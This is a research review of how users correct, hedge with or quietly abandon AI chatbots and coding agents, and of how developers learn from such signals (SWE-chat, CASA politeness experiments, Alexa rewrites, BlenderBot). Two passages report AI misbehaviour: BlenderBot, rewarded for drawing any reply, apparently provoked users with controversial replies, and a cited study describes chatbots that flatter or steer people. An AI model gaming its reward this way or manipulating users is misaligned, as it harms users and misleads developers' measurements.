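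This may be partly because errors in code are easier to notice. When a program crashes, the user can tell that something is wrong, but someone who asks for the capital of Australia has to know it already or look it up to spot a wrong answer. Pushback reached 74% for work on the visible parts of websites and apps, where users can see the result immediately. But design is also a matter of taste, so many of those objections may not be about mistakes.

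The coding figures also mix agent errors with users' changes of mind. The labelling model's instructions list "on second thought, skip the tests" as a correction, even though the agent had done nothing wrong. Complete changes of direction seem to be uncommon. In a separate set of labels, users changed their overall goal in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote practically all the code and in 8.0% of the others. Smaller changes of mind would still count as corrections, and the paper does not report how many there were.

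One way to distinguish corrections of mistakes from changes of mind is to ask whether the user would still have objected if the agent had acted differently. A user won't object to a mistake the agent avoids, but a user who has changed their mind will ask for something new anyway. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) ran a similar test on 89 recorded coding sessions. They used a language model to play each user and replayed the session with two agents, one told to avoid whatever the real user had objected to and the other told to repeat it.

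The agent that avoided those actions won 66.3% of the comparisons, on a score that combined task success with how few messages the user had to send. This suggests that the agent could have avoided at least some of the things users objected to. The evidence is indirect, because the simulated users and the agents' instructions were based on the same recordings. With three other ways of simulating the user, the advantage was small and not statistically significant.

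The pushback rate also depends on an imperfect classifier. Two of the researchers who built SWE-chat independently labelled 90 messages as pushback or not, and agreed on 94.4% of them. The model that labelled the full collection, Qwen3.5-9B, matched the researchers' final labels on only 79% of a 100-message test set, and on 67% when it also had to choose the type. A more accurate model was available, but it cost much more to run. If misses and false alarms roughly cancel out, 45.7% could still be close to the true rate, but Baumann and colleagues warn against taking the labels at face value.

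An interruption is easier to detect because the log records it directly. By itself, it only signals the agent to stop, so it carries as little information as "Wrong", but its timing can add more. Users often interrupted just as the agent finished its plan and was about to change files, which suggests that they disliked the plan. In another case, a user asked for an update to a project's introductory README file, and the agent started running installation commands instead. The user stopped it and resent the original request word for word.

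Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, so it may miss information that users would readily give if asked, as the hymn user did.

Developers also reject work silently by deleting it. Only 59.4% of the lines agents wrote ended up in the version of the project that the developer saved, and developers deleted another 29.8%. In 92 of 100 deletions checked, the code had not reappeared in any form. These absent corrections are much better evidence than a closed chat window because the log shows exactly which lines the developer didn't want. It doesn't show why, and a developer may delete code that works.

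Developers kept more of the code, 65.0%, when the agent wrote practically everything. Baumann and colleagues note that the code may have been better, or developers may have checked it less carefully. The collection may also be missing the worst failures, because it doesn't include sessions where the developer gave up on the agent's work and saved none of it.

The share of code that survived also rose, from 44.3% in the first release in April to 59.4% in the September release. The pushback rate stayed fairly stable between January and September. Many new projects had joined by September, so the increase in surviving code may not be due to better agents. If it is, users may have raised their demands as the agents improved and kept objecting at about the same rate.

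### What the logs show about tone

Shao and colleagues also had each Claude conversation labelled for politeness. The labels were 81.5% blunt, 11.6% neutral, 5.6% polite, 0.9% rude and 0.4% deferential. "Blunt" meant terse commands or bare requests, without softening or acknowledgement of Claude's replies. "Polite" covered "please" and "thank you", expressions of appreciation, and hedging.

These labels describe whole conversations, so they don't show that most people correct chatbots bluntly. About half of the conversations had no friction, and many of those probably contained nothing to correct. A user who writes ten bare commands and then asks "Isn't it Canberra?" could easily be labeled "blunt" even though the only correction was soft, and one who opens with "please" and later writes "Wrong" could be labeled "polite". The paper does not report tone separately for the conversations that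 had friction, and even that breakdown would not show how users worded their corrections.

The other studies have a different weakness. Their classifiers may find direct corrections more easily than softened ones, and none of the studies reports how often this happens. The SWE-chat instructions give some reason to suspect it, because they tell the model to lean towards pushback when a message contains words such as "wrong", "broken" or "you missed", but give "why did you use a list here?" as an example of a message that is not pushback. That question may be sincere, but it may also be a tactful way of saying that the list was a mistake.

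WildChat contains softened corrections that a list of complaint words would miss. After GPT gave one user a settings file for a browser extension, the user asked, "doesn't it need a name field", and the model agreed that the field was required. Another user asked how to say "I'm hungry" in Thai and replied to the model's suggestion with "i thought its hiu khao?" Shao and colleagues use this conversation as an example of friction and describe the message as a correction. So a labelling scheme can include softened corrections, but one chosen example does not show how many a classifier would find.

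Researchers could test whether a classifier misses softened corrections by writing a direct and a softened version of each of a set of real corrections, with the same information in both, and comparing how many of each it detects. If it misses more of the softened versions, the detected corrections will make users look blunter than they are. A developer who trains on those corrections will also learn less from users who tend to soften theirs.

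## Are people polite to computers? The experiments and their replication

The user who asked GPT-4 "isn't it 8758 not 11195?" may have been polite or unsure, and we can't tell which from the chat log. An experiment can provide better evidence, because a researcher can keep a machine's performance the same and change only who asks people to judge it. Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University did this in the early 1990s and concluded that people are polite to computers. The idea influenced research on how people treat machines for decades, but another researcher who repeated the experiment in 2022 did not find the effect.

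### Rating a computer to its face

Students usually speak more kindly about a teacher when the teacher asks for their opinion than when a stranger does. The experiment tests whether people extend this courtesy to computers. If they do, they should rate a computer higher when it asks about its own performance than when a second computer asks.

Nass and his colleagues published the first results in 1994, and *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) describes the full procedure. Thirty Stanford undergraduates, all daily computer users, each worked with a computer tutor. It showed them 20 facts about American culture, such as "Forty-three percent of American teenagers kiss on the first date", and asked how much they already knew about each. The students believed that the computer was choosing facts to suit them, but everyone saw the same 20. After a 12-question test, the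 computer told every student that the same eight answers were correct. It also praised its own teaching, with remarks such as "this computer performed extremely well", so a polite student would be expected to agree.

The students then rated the tutoring and the scoring on 21 adjectives, such as "helpful", "competent" and "fair". Ten did this on the computer they had just used, ten on an identical computer in another room, and ten on paper. The researchers had tried to remove anything that might make the machine seem human. It had no face or voice, and it called itself "this computer" rather than "I".

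According to *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023), students who rated a computer on that same computer gave it an average of 5.6, while those who answered on a different computer gave it 4.5. Students who answered on paper also gave lower ratings than the same-computer group. Nass's team found the same pattern with a computer that spoke.

The researchers interpreted the gap as politeness because the tutor, test and questions were identical, so only the questioner's identity should have mattered. They also compared how much the ratings varied, since polite answers should be more alike than honest ones. The ratings did vary less on the same computer (an average standard deviation of 2.0, against 2.5 on the other).

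The students denied being polite to a machine, which Nass's team took as a sign that the courtesy was automatic. As Bar-Or and colleagues summarise the explanation, people learn social rules so thoroughly that a familiar situation triggers the rules before people stop to notice that a computer has no feelings to hurt. This became known as the "computers are social actors" (CASA) theory.

Each group had only ten people, and small experiments that find an effect tend to exaggerate it. Moving to another room could also have lowered the ratings a little by putting some distance between the students and the lesson. More importantly for this report, nobody in the experiment corrected anything. The computer had made no mistake that the students knew of, and it prompted them for their opinion, whereas a chatbot user has to notice an error and object without being asked.

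### The 2022 replication

Heyselaar, a researcher at Radboud University, followed the original scripts with 132 participants, whose average age was about 23. She left out the paper group because the original researchers had conceded that switching to paper might itself affect the ratings. Seventy-four participants rated the tutor on the same computer, and 58 rated it on an identical one next door. Both groups gave it an average of 5.7, with nearly equal variation (2.2 on the same computer and 2.1 on the other).

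The gap in the original experiment was roughly one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for a study of politeness. Heyselaar's sample gives a margin of error of about a third of a standard deviation either way, so she could have missed a slight tendency to be polite, but not an effect close to the size Nass reported.

She attributes the change to novelty. Students in the early 1990s used computers mainly for email and word processing, and a machine that taught them, marked their answers and commented on its own performance was new to them. On this account, people treat a technology as a social partner while it is unfamiliar and stop once they are used to it, so any politeness to chatbots should also fade. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* replies that chatbots are still new and give much stronger social cues than desktop computers did.

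Other results fit the novelty account poorly. In *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, 25 people who had never used a handheld computer tried out handheld computers or a smartphone. The technology was new to them, yet they named more things they disliked, and fewer they liked, when the device was present, perhaps because having it there reminded them of its faults. Heyselaar herself counts a 2018 smartphone experiment by Carolus and colleagues among the studies that found social behaviour, and smartphones were hardly new by then.

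She also says the politeness theory could still be right. People now expect computers to share data, so the participants next door may have assumed that the first machine would receive their ratings, in which case both groups may have been polite. The averages are compatible with this, since both were close to the 5.6 that Nass's students gave on the same computer. But the two studies tested students almost thirty years apart and on different continents, so their scores are not really comparable, and Heyselaar did not measure what her participants believed about the machines.

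The same problem would affect any version of the experiment with a chatbot. Users know the company behind it can store what they type, and a second chat window would not feel like a separate listener. A better version, which nobody appears to have published, would plant an error in a chatbot's answer, then have half the participants tell the chatbot what was wrong and the other half tell an independent researcher who promises not to pass it on. If people hedged more or reported fewer errors when addressing the chatbot, that would be good evidence of courtesy.

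### How people write to chatbots and to human agents

Other researchers have compared how people write to chatbots and to humans, and most of them find less courtesy towards the chatbot. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) of Amazon had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score customer-service messages from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness and formality, 5.3% higher for grammar and 1.4% higher for variety of vocabulary. The messages did not differ significantly in informativeness, clarity or emotion.

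Users were curter with chatbots than with people but gave them about as much information. To illustrate the curt style, the researchers had Claude rewrite a courteous request for help with a trip, and it produced "paris next month. flights hotels?" The short version kept the destination, the date and both requests. If corrections follow the same pattern, those made to chatbots would be blunter but give developers nearly as much information.

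That is far from certain, because Zhang and Yu looked at the opening phase of each conversation, when users explain what they need and the chatbot has had little chance to make a mistake. The politeness score also includes formality, so a user who types in lower case and skips "please" may get a low score without meaning to be rude. Amazon has not released the data, and the paper gives only percentages, but on a scale that ends at 5, a 14.5% gap can't be more than about 0.6 of a point. The researchers also did not assign people to a human or a chatbot, so the two groups may have had different problems to solve.

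Gnewuch and colleagues (2024), whose work Zhang and Yu describe, studied a single service in which humans and software shared the replying. Customers who knew humans were involved wrote longer messages in more complex sentences, mainly because they wanted to make a good impression. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found something similar in interviews, where people deferred to or appeased the interviewer more when it was presented as a human than when it was presented as a computer.

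These results bear on one explanation for hedging, which is that users hedge to avoid looking foolish. This motive should be weaker with a chatbot, which is a much less threatening audience than a colleague. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) also found that people worried less about judgement when software interviewed them, but they put in less effort and gave shallower answers. The study did not look at corrections. If the same pattern held there, more people would be willing to write "Wrong" and fewer would be willing to explain what was wrong.

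Some habits do carry over from human conversation. People unconsciously pick up each other's wording, and *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) found that they do this with language models at about the same rate as with other people, in all eight languages studied. An earlier study had found a difference between bots and humans, but the newer paper suggests that the older bots were too incoherent to trigger the habit. Hedging could work the same way, since a user may type "I think" without deciding to be polite. "Please" and "thank you" are easier to drop on purpose, so a user who omits them may still soften the message in other ways.

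In an experiment with 1,684 people, Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn (2025) found in *Mind your manners* that politeness to an AI system declined as the session went on, apart from a brief recovery at the start of a second task. The decline was faster than in a set of conversations between humans, and slower when the system had a human face as its icon. Users can correct the system only after it has replied, so they may already be less polite by then than they were at the start.

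*Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024), a study of real chatbot logs, found the opposite pattern. Users were more likely to write "please" in later messages than in their first, and the paper suggests that they start out treating the chatbot like a search engine and come to treat it more like a person. But later messages came only from users who had chosen to stay, and they may have been politer, or better served, from the beginning. Lazebnik and colleagues gave people set tasks, which makes the decline in politeness they found more convincing. Their finding still comes from only one model, which Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) date to between May and July 2024 in *No Universal Courtesy*.

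Lazebnik and colleagues' results also count slightly against the novelty account, which predicts that people become less polite to AI as they get used to it. After adjusting for other differences between participants, they found that people who used AI every day were a little more polite to it.

These results fit Shao and colleagues' finding that 81.5% of Claude conversations were blunt, but neither the results nor that figure shows how people word a correction.

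### Other reasons to hedge or say nothing

Politeness is only one reason a user might soften or withhold a correction. People also dislike giving bad news, a reluctance that the psychologists Rosen and Tesser called the MUM effect. Some users are unsure of their facts, don't want to make the effort, or expect the chatbot to ignore them. For each explanation, the table gives a result that would support it.

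| Reason | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Habit from human conversation | People hedge as much with a chatbot as with a person, even about facts they know for certain |
| Dislike of giving bad news | People hedge more when the failure is serious or the chatbot seems likely to take it badly |
| Doubt about their own knowledge | Hedges disappear when people are sure of the right answer |
| Effort | People correct more errors when a correction takes one click |
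| Belief that correcting is pointless | People correct more errors after they see a correction work |

Nass's experiment could not separate the first two reasons, since both predict kinder ratings on the same computer. Users can stay silent either to save effort or to be courteous, but when they do write something, saving effort makes the correction shorter ("Wrong") and courtesy makes it longer ("I think that may be wrong").

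#### Sparing the machine, or oneself

Whether people prefer kind or honest feedback depends on who receives it. In *Selective (dis)honesty*, Cantarero and Białek ran two studies in which 886 participants judged people giving feedback on poor work. Participants considered people who gave overly kind feedback more moral than those who were honest, but preferred honest feedback for themselves and for others in general. For recipients who took criticism badly, they preferred the person who gave overly kind feedback. If users apply the same standard to software, they should be honest with a chatbot unless they think it is easily hurt.

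But people may avoid giving bad news for their own comfort, even if the recipient has no feelings. In *Believing in BERT* (2016), an experiment on how a robot can regain trust after an error, participants sometimes lied to the robot. The researchers could not tell whether the participants were trying to spare the robot, themselves or both. The same uncertainty would apply to a user who thanks a chatbot for a useless answer and leaves.

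#### Doubt

Of the five reasons, doubt has the most direct support from conversations with language models, although much of it consists of individual cases. *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (2025) reports one such case, from an experiment in which students discussed questions with a language model. The student began with the right answer, while the model had a wrong answer and the highest confidence rating on the researchers' scale. By the end of the discussion, the student had switched to the wrong answer and was more confident in it than they had been in the right one. A developer reading the log would see the user come to agree with the model, and might count that as approval.

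Another student in the same research knew a rule for prescribing medicines to children that the model had missed. This time the model had low confidence in its answer, and it changed to the correct one when the student told it the rule. The two cases differ in several ways, so they can't show how much the model's confidence mattered, but they show that a user who has the right answer won't necessarily insist on it.

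Users have to notice an error before they can correct it. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people answered questions with help from a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. When it was wrong, confident participants and those who knew more about chatbots were more likely to reach the right answer, while those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to. The study measured final answers rather than what participants told the chatbot. Trusting users who accept a false answer leave it uncorrected because they believe it, not out of politeness.

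People who suspect an error express it in different ways. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants could type a follow-up question to a language model's answer. The researchers classed 14.5% of these follow-ups as expressions of doubt or disagreement. Some were blunt, such as "There is no way you are correct here", while another participant asked, "Wouldn't that be less than two thirds?" The second looks like a softened correction, but the participant may have phrased it as a question only because the box was for questions. Chat products don't label the box for the user's next message that way, so a question there is a slightly better sign of doubt or tact.

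A further 28.5% asked for sources or explanations. A question like "How did you make this determination?" could come from a curious participant or from one who was sure the answer was wrong but preferred not to say so.

#### Effort and futility

The most detailed evidence on effort and futility comes from *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reports interviews with 16 people about what they do when a chatbot goes wrong. Eleven were experienced users at technology companies and universities. Most of these said they often just repeated or rephrased the request, one of them "out of sheer laziness". Several found it hard to explain what was wrong with a reply. Others had learned not to expect much from correcting the chatbot, because it apologised and then gave the same answer, much as GPT-3.5 did with the Nancy B. case. One would stop giving feedback once a chatbot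 had got basic things wrong more than twice.

Participants hardly mention politeness in these accounts. One said of starting a new chat, "I usually yell at it three or four times first." The researchers identified four barriers to good feedback: the chatbot loses track of the goal, its claims take work to check, users find problems hard to put into words, and they give too little detail.

That is weaker evidence against politeness than it appears. Sharma and colleagues sorted the interviews using the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which tell speakers to be relevant, truthful, clear and suitably informative. Bar-Or and colleagues point out that Grice knew the list omitted "Be polite". A scheme built on the maxims has no obvious place for a user who holds back out of tact. Interviews are also a poor way to detect an automatic habit, since Nass's students denied being polite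 too.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a different design would help. Twenty people did one task with ChatGPT and another with FeedbackGPT, a prototype with six aids for giving feedback, each aimed at one of the barriers. They gave more and better feedback with the prototype. This is good evidence that a chatbot's design suppresses some corrections that users would otherwise make. Because the study tested the aids together, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from saving effort and how much from helping people put their feedback into words.

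#### Experience with AI

The clearest group difference in these studies is between experienced users and novices. The other five people Sharma and colleagues interviewed were school teachers, retired people, domestic workers and school leavers. They mostly asked chatbots about everyday matters such as health and clothes, and all five tended to give up when a conversation went badly. Four said they had not known they could give feedback, and three said ChatGPT had never prompted them for it. Like the hymn user, they might have said more if asked.

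*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) describes a similar problem with chatbots that flatter or steer people. A few participants did not challenge this behaviour because they doubted themselves or trusted the system. One, who rated their knowledge of AI at one out of five, would "immediately assume that the AI is right" when it placed them in the top 1–2% of people. Another, who rated theirs at two, took a possibly biased suggestion as objective fact.

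Both findings are based on only a few people, and Sharma's novices differed from the experienced users in occupation and in what they used chatbots for. If the pattern holds more widely, the corrections developers collect will come disproportionately from people who already know how chatbots fail. The errors that novices accept will be missing from the data, even the ones novices encounter most often.

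There is no comparable evidence on culture or language. Researchers have compared how groups phrase requests to chatbots, but a group that asks politely may still correct bluntly. The studies that recorded criticism did not compare cultures.

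## Voice assistants and the users who say nothing

A classifier can find a correction in a chat log only if the user wrote one. Developers of voice assistants worked on this problem before chatbots became popular. When a spoken command fails, people often just rephrase it. Amazon's researchers used these second attempts to improve Alexa.

### How Alexa learned from second attempts

Suppose a user asks for the band Imagine Dragons, but Alexa transcribes the request as "play maj and dragons" and replies that it can't find the artist. Some users give up, some ask for pop music instead, and some say "play imagine dragons" more clearly. Those who repeat the request never say that Alexa got it wrong, but their second request contains the right answer, just as an explicit correction like "No, the capital is Canberra" does.

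Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, describe a system that turned such pairs into rules for rewriting failed requests. The system dates from a time when Alexa matched short commands to a list of known actions, but it shows how a company changed a product for millions of people using corrections that nobody had stated.

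The researchers began with three months of anonymised logs. They divided each customer's requests into sessions, with no more than 45 seconds between consecutive requests, so that a request and its rewording would usually fall in the same session. They then replaced each request with Alexa's interpretation of it. "Play despicable me", for example, became a request for music from an album of that name. This grouped different wordings of the same request and made patterns easier to find.

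The researchers also labeled each session a success or a failure. A session was a failure if the user cut Alexa off with a word such as "stop", or gave up after Alexa couldn't carry out the last request. With a few exceptions, they counted all other sessions as successes. They therefore treated silence as approval, so a user who asked for one song, heard another and let it play would have counted as satisfied.

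They combined the sessions into an absorbing Markov chain. A Markov chain models movement between states, where the chance of each move depends only on the current state. An absorbing chain has final states, which here were success and failure. The other states were the interpreted requests, and the chance of moving from one request to another was how often users had done so.

For example, suppose Alexa transcribes the requests of 100 users as "play maj and dragons". Sixty of them next say "play imagine dragons", 20 say "play dragons band", and 20 give up. Half of those who say "play dragons band" then say "play imagine dragons", and the other half give up. In total, 70 users reach "play imagine dragons". If that request works 90% of the time, it scores 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 as a replacement. The original request never works, so it scores 0, and Alexa should rewrite it as "play imagine dragons".

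In general, for an original request *s* and a possible replacement *t*, the score is

Φ(*t*) = P(success | *t*) × Σₙ P⁽ⁿ⁾(*t* | *s*)

where P⁽ⁿ⁾(*t* | *s*) is the chance of getting from *s* to *t* in exactly *n* steps. The sum covers routes of every length, which is how the users who tried "play dragons band" first came to be included. The system chose the request with the highest score, and if that was the original, it left the request alone. There were about a million interpretations, too many for the full calculation, so the researchers followed routes of up to five steps.

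Amazon stored each rule as a pair, such as "play babe shark" and "play baby shark". When any customer said the first, Alexa acted on the second without asking, because the researchers thought constant requests for confirmation would annoy people. A rule needed support from a minimum number of customers, so one person's odd rewording could not create a rule. Amazon updated the rules daily and removed those that did significantly worse than the original requests.

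### What live use showed

Human annotators judged 5,679 of the rewrites and found 93.4% accurate. A neural network trained on pairs of failed and successful requests reached 55.2% on the same requests. In a live test lasting more than two weeks, the rewrites reduced the rate of failed interactions by more than 30%. This figure seems to cover only requests that had a rewrite, not everything people said to Alexa.

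Three months after the launch, rewrites that had significantly improved results outnumbered those that had made them worse by 11.8 to 1. Human annotators had found almost the same ratio, 12 to 1. Their check matters because Amazon's automatic failure detector used only the user's words and Alexa's response, and could easily miss a user who put up with the wrong song.

Some rewrites did more than fix misheard words. Alexa failed to interpret "don't ever play that song again", so the system changed it to a supported command, "thumbs down this song". Another rewrite corrected the frequency when users gave the wrong one for a radio station.

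The bad rewrites show the risk of treating every second attempt as a correction. One rule changed a request for Lil Wayne's album "Carter Five" into a request for "Carter Four". Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest that, for a time, Alexa had often failed to play the newer album, so users had settled for a similar one. The system treated this second choice as what they had originally wanted. Another rule replaced "play swaggy playlist" with "shuffle my songs", because users who had tried many different requests tended to end up with a general one.

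### When a fix hides the problem

The 2019 rules were the same for every customer. *Personalized Query Rewriting in Conversational AI Agents* (2020) added each customer's past requests. For example, if a customer had once asked Alexa to set the laundry room to yellow, that record could help Alexa repair a garbled request to set the room to white.

A more basic problem was that a successful rule changed the data the system learned from. In *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI*, Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues (2022) give the example of users who ask for the song "Team" by Lorde, which Alexa hears as "play theme". At first they reword the request, and the system learns to replace it with "play team by lorde". Once the rule works, they no longer need to reword it. The logs then show people saying "play theme" and being satisfied, so the system treats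 the request as correct and drops the rule. The failures return, users start rewording again, and the cycle repeats.

Adding every rewrite to the chain as if the user had said it would cause the opposite error. If the system wrongly changed "play la da dee" to "play lady", users would object, and their objections would count partly against the original request, even though it had worked.

The 2022 system instead compared how well a request worked with and without its rewrite, and gave the rewrite more weight if it helped. Ponnusamy and colleagues report that this reduced failures by up to 31.22% in relative terms. To interpret silence correctly, the system had to track both what Alexa had changed and what users had said.

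### Which errors drew a complaint

A failed request for a song is usually obvious and gives the user a clear reason to try again, but a mistake in casual conversation is easier to ignore. *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot* (See and Manning, 2021) studied Chirpy Cardinal, Stanford University's entry in an Amazon competition for chatbots that could hold a conversation. Alexa customers in the United States who said "let's chat" between December 2019 and June 2020 might be connected to it. The study covers the part of the chatbot that used GPT-2, a language model far weaker than current ones, to ask people about their lives and feelings.

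An annotator examined 100 random replies and found errors in 53. Users expressed dissatisfaction immediately after only eight of those, or 15%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 27%. The rate is low even though the researchers counted asking what the bot meant and ending the conversation as dissatisfaction, and satisfied users end conversations too. Some users helped the bot after an error, like one who explained that to clean a room, "you pick things up and put them away".

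Users were least tolerant of repetition, which made six of the eight kinds of dissatisfaction more likely. When the bot was unclear or insulting, they were more likely to ask to change the subject. When it ignored them or responded to something they had never said, they tended to complain that it had misheard.

Errors of reasoning had much less effect. In one example, a user said their cat had thrown up on the couch, the bot asked if they had got a new cat, and the user replied "what". But across the study, reasoning errors were the only kind with no significant link to any form of dissatisfaction. Yet when the user had spoken clearly and wasn't already dissatisfied, they were the most common kind, appearing in 17.4% of replies. See and Manning suggest that they disrupted the conversation less because the reply was at least on topic. A developer who relied on complaints would hear more about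 the bot repeating itself than about its poor reasoning.

Complaints also depended on users' attitudes. When the bot asked "What are you up to today?", some users found the question harmless, while others replied with things like "are you spying on me". Users complained most about privacy when the bot asked about their emotions or living situation. They were more comfortable talking about pets and siblings than about partners and older relatives. Privacy complaints were not significantly linked to the errors the annotator had marked, so two users could judge the same acceptable question very differently.

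If the bot hadn't dealt with a user's earlier dissatisfaction, the user was more likely to criticise it or quit after its next error, and more likely to be offensive even after a good reply. A complaint may therefore have little to do with the reply just before it, even though a developer would normally blame that reply.

See and Manning describe the users as generally polite because most did not complain openly. But their data can't show whether users stayed quiet out of courtesy. Half of the conversations with Chirpy Cardinal lasted less than two minutes and 16 seconds, and users may not have thought such a short chat with a machine was worth correcting.

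#### Predicting dissatisfaction

Even a small share of complaints was useful in a collection of almost 400,000 exchanges. The researchers labelled 3,240 user messages by hand and built a classifier that labelled new messages by comparing them with these. They used the classifier's labels to train a second model to predict, from the conversation and the bot's reply, whether the user's next message would express dissatisfaction.

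Across different conversations, the predictions correlated only weakly with users' actual dissatisfaction (0.28, where 1 is a perfect match) and almost not at all with whether the bot had made an error (0.02). The predictor relied more on signs that the user was already annoyed. It was therefore poor at detecting errors, but it could still be useful for choosing between replies to the same user, because the user's existing mood would be the same for each possible reply.

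The researchers tested this on 270 conversations in which the user had been clear and wasn't already dissatisfied. The bot wrote 20 replies for each, and the predictor chose the one it rated least likely to cause dissatisfaction. A judge compared this reply with one picked at random from the other 19, without knowing which was which. The judge preferred the predictor's choice in 46.3% of cases and the random one in 35.6%, and had no preference in the rest.

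That is a modest improvement, based on one person's judgement. It also came partly from the predictor learning which questions leave users less dissatisfied. In the past conversations, "Did you have fun?" had led to less dissatisfaction than "What happened?" Asking pleasant questions makes the chat nicer but doesn't make the bot more accurate.

### Training on what users do next

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot, a social chatbot that Meta had put online. They judged each reply by what the user did next instead of looking for complaints. In one version, a reply was good if the user answered it. In others, the answer also had to be long, positive or joyful.

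For each version, the researchers trained a classifier to predict whether a reply would get the desired response. BlenderBot then wrote 20 possible replies, and the classifier chose the most promising. Crowdworkers compared these choices with the original BlenderBot's replies. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons the new version won minus the percentage it lost.

| What counted as a good sign | Lead over original | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
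|---|---|---|---|
| None (original BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User answered | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Answer of at least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| Answer of at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Positive answer of at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Joyful answer of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Only two versions in the table, those based on 20-word answers and on joy, were significantly better than the original at the 5% level. Rewarding the bot for getting any answer at all didn't improve its replies and made them more controversial and unfriendly. Pang and colleagues suggest that the bot was provoking people into answering. Rewarding joy halved the share of controversial replies, though the researchers warn that a bot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects such as injustice. All of these signals also made BlenderBot ask for information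 more often, which can keep a conversation going whether or not the user wants to continue.

The length of a user's next message is a particularly poor guide to factual accuracy. "Wrong" is one word long, so it would correctly count against the reply before it. But "isn't it 8758 not 11195?" has five words, so GPT-4's error about the asteroid would count as a good reply under the five-word rule. The user who pasted 175 words about Nancy B. would make GPT-3.5's mistake count as a good reply even under the 20-word rule. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a long message may be a tirade, and they call their signals coarse. The signals suit a social chatbot better, because keeping people talking is part of its purpose.

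### Why users stay silent

After an error, a user may say nothing because they didn't notice it, didn't think it was worth a message, or left. A developer needs different evidence to identify each reason.

#### Users who don't notice

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) reports how often people check a chatbot's answers. The company used a language model to look for 11 habits in 9,830 conversations on Claude.ai from one week in January 2026. Users checked facts in 8.7% of the conversations, questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8%, and pointed out that Claude might be missing context in 20.3%.

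Users checked even less when Claude produced something like a document, a piece of code or an app. They fact-checked in 5.5% of those conversations, compared with 9.2% of the others, and also questioned Claude's reasoning less often. Anthropic suggests that people may be less critical of work that looks finished. But users may also have cared more about how the result looked than about facts, or tested it outside the chat by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague.

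These figures don't measure how often users miss errors, because the study did not establish which of Claude's statements were false. Many conversations may have contained no fact worth checking, and users can check a claim in another window or against what they already know without leaving a trace in the chat. On the other hand, the sample left out conversations without several exchanges, so it misses people who accepted the first answer and left. The figures show that visible checking is uncommon, even among users whom Anthropic expects to be more comfortable with AI than most people.

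#### Users who notice but don't write

Some users notice an error and carry on, because the answer is good enough or they can fix it themselves. Their next message, if they send one, may still show that they were dissatisfied. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) tested whether a model could detect dissatisfaction from a user's next message, using the users' own reports as the correct labels. The model could do so to some extent, and a change from the user's earlier behaviour or style seemed to be a useful clue. For instance, someone who usually writes full sentences but suddenly sends "ok, next" may be disappointed by the last answer, or may just be in a hurry.

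Making errors easier to report, or asking about them directly, might reveal what these users know, but neither would help with an error that the user never noticed.

#### Users who leave

When a user leaves, the reason is hard to interpret because satisfied users leave too. The 2019 Alexa system counted leaving as a success unless Alexa had visibly failed, while BlenderBot's simplest signal always counted it as a failure. Each rule made some sense for its product, since a person who has got the right song has no reason to keep talking, and a person who leaves a social chat may be bored. A chatbot that answers factual questions can't safely use either rule. Someone who asks for the capital of Australia may close the window because the chatbot correctly said Canberra, because it said Sydney and they believed it, or because it said Sydney and they knew that was wrong and gave up.

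A quick restart, like the one by the person asking about Nancy B., can show the chatbot's developer that the first answer failed. If the user opens a search engine instead, the developer usually won't find out about the failure.

### A reliable topic that looks worse

Unnoticed errors can mislead a developer even when every complaint is justified. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions about medieval history and 1,000 about spreadsheet formulas. It makes twice as many errors about history, but users rarely know enough to notice them. A faulty formula is easier to notice because it often gives an error message or an absurd total. For both topics, half of the users who notice an error report it.

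| | A: medieval history | B: spreadsheet formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong answers | 200 | 100 |
| Errors that users notice | 50 (a quarter) | 80 (four fifths) |
| Complaints | 25 | 40 |

The spreadsheet answers attract more complaints although they are more reliable, so a developer who set priorities by complaints would work on spreadsheets first. Collecting more data would not help. A million answers on each topic would produce about 40,000 complaints about spreadsheets and 25,000 about the other topic, which would only make the developer more confident in the wrong order.

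Complaints could also fall without any improvement in accuracy. If a new version of the chatbot made as many errors about history but wrote more convincingly, users might notice only one error in ten. Complaints would drop from 25 to 10, and the new version would look much better than the old one.

### What eBay's missing ratings can and can't fix

Online marketplaces have a similar problem with silent customers. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) note in *Learning from Online Ratings* that buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one. They cite Nosko and Tadelis (2015), who treated missing ratings on eBay as information by dividing a seller's positive ratings by the number of sales rather than the number of ratings.

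Suppose two sellers each make 100 sales. One receives 80 positive ratings and the other 50, and neither receives a negative one. Both have a perfect record by the usual measure, the percentage of ratings that are positive. Positive ratings as a share of sales are 80% and 50%, which suggests that the second seller disappointed more buyers, although that seller's customers may simply be less inclined to leave ratings.

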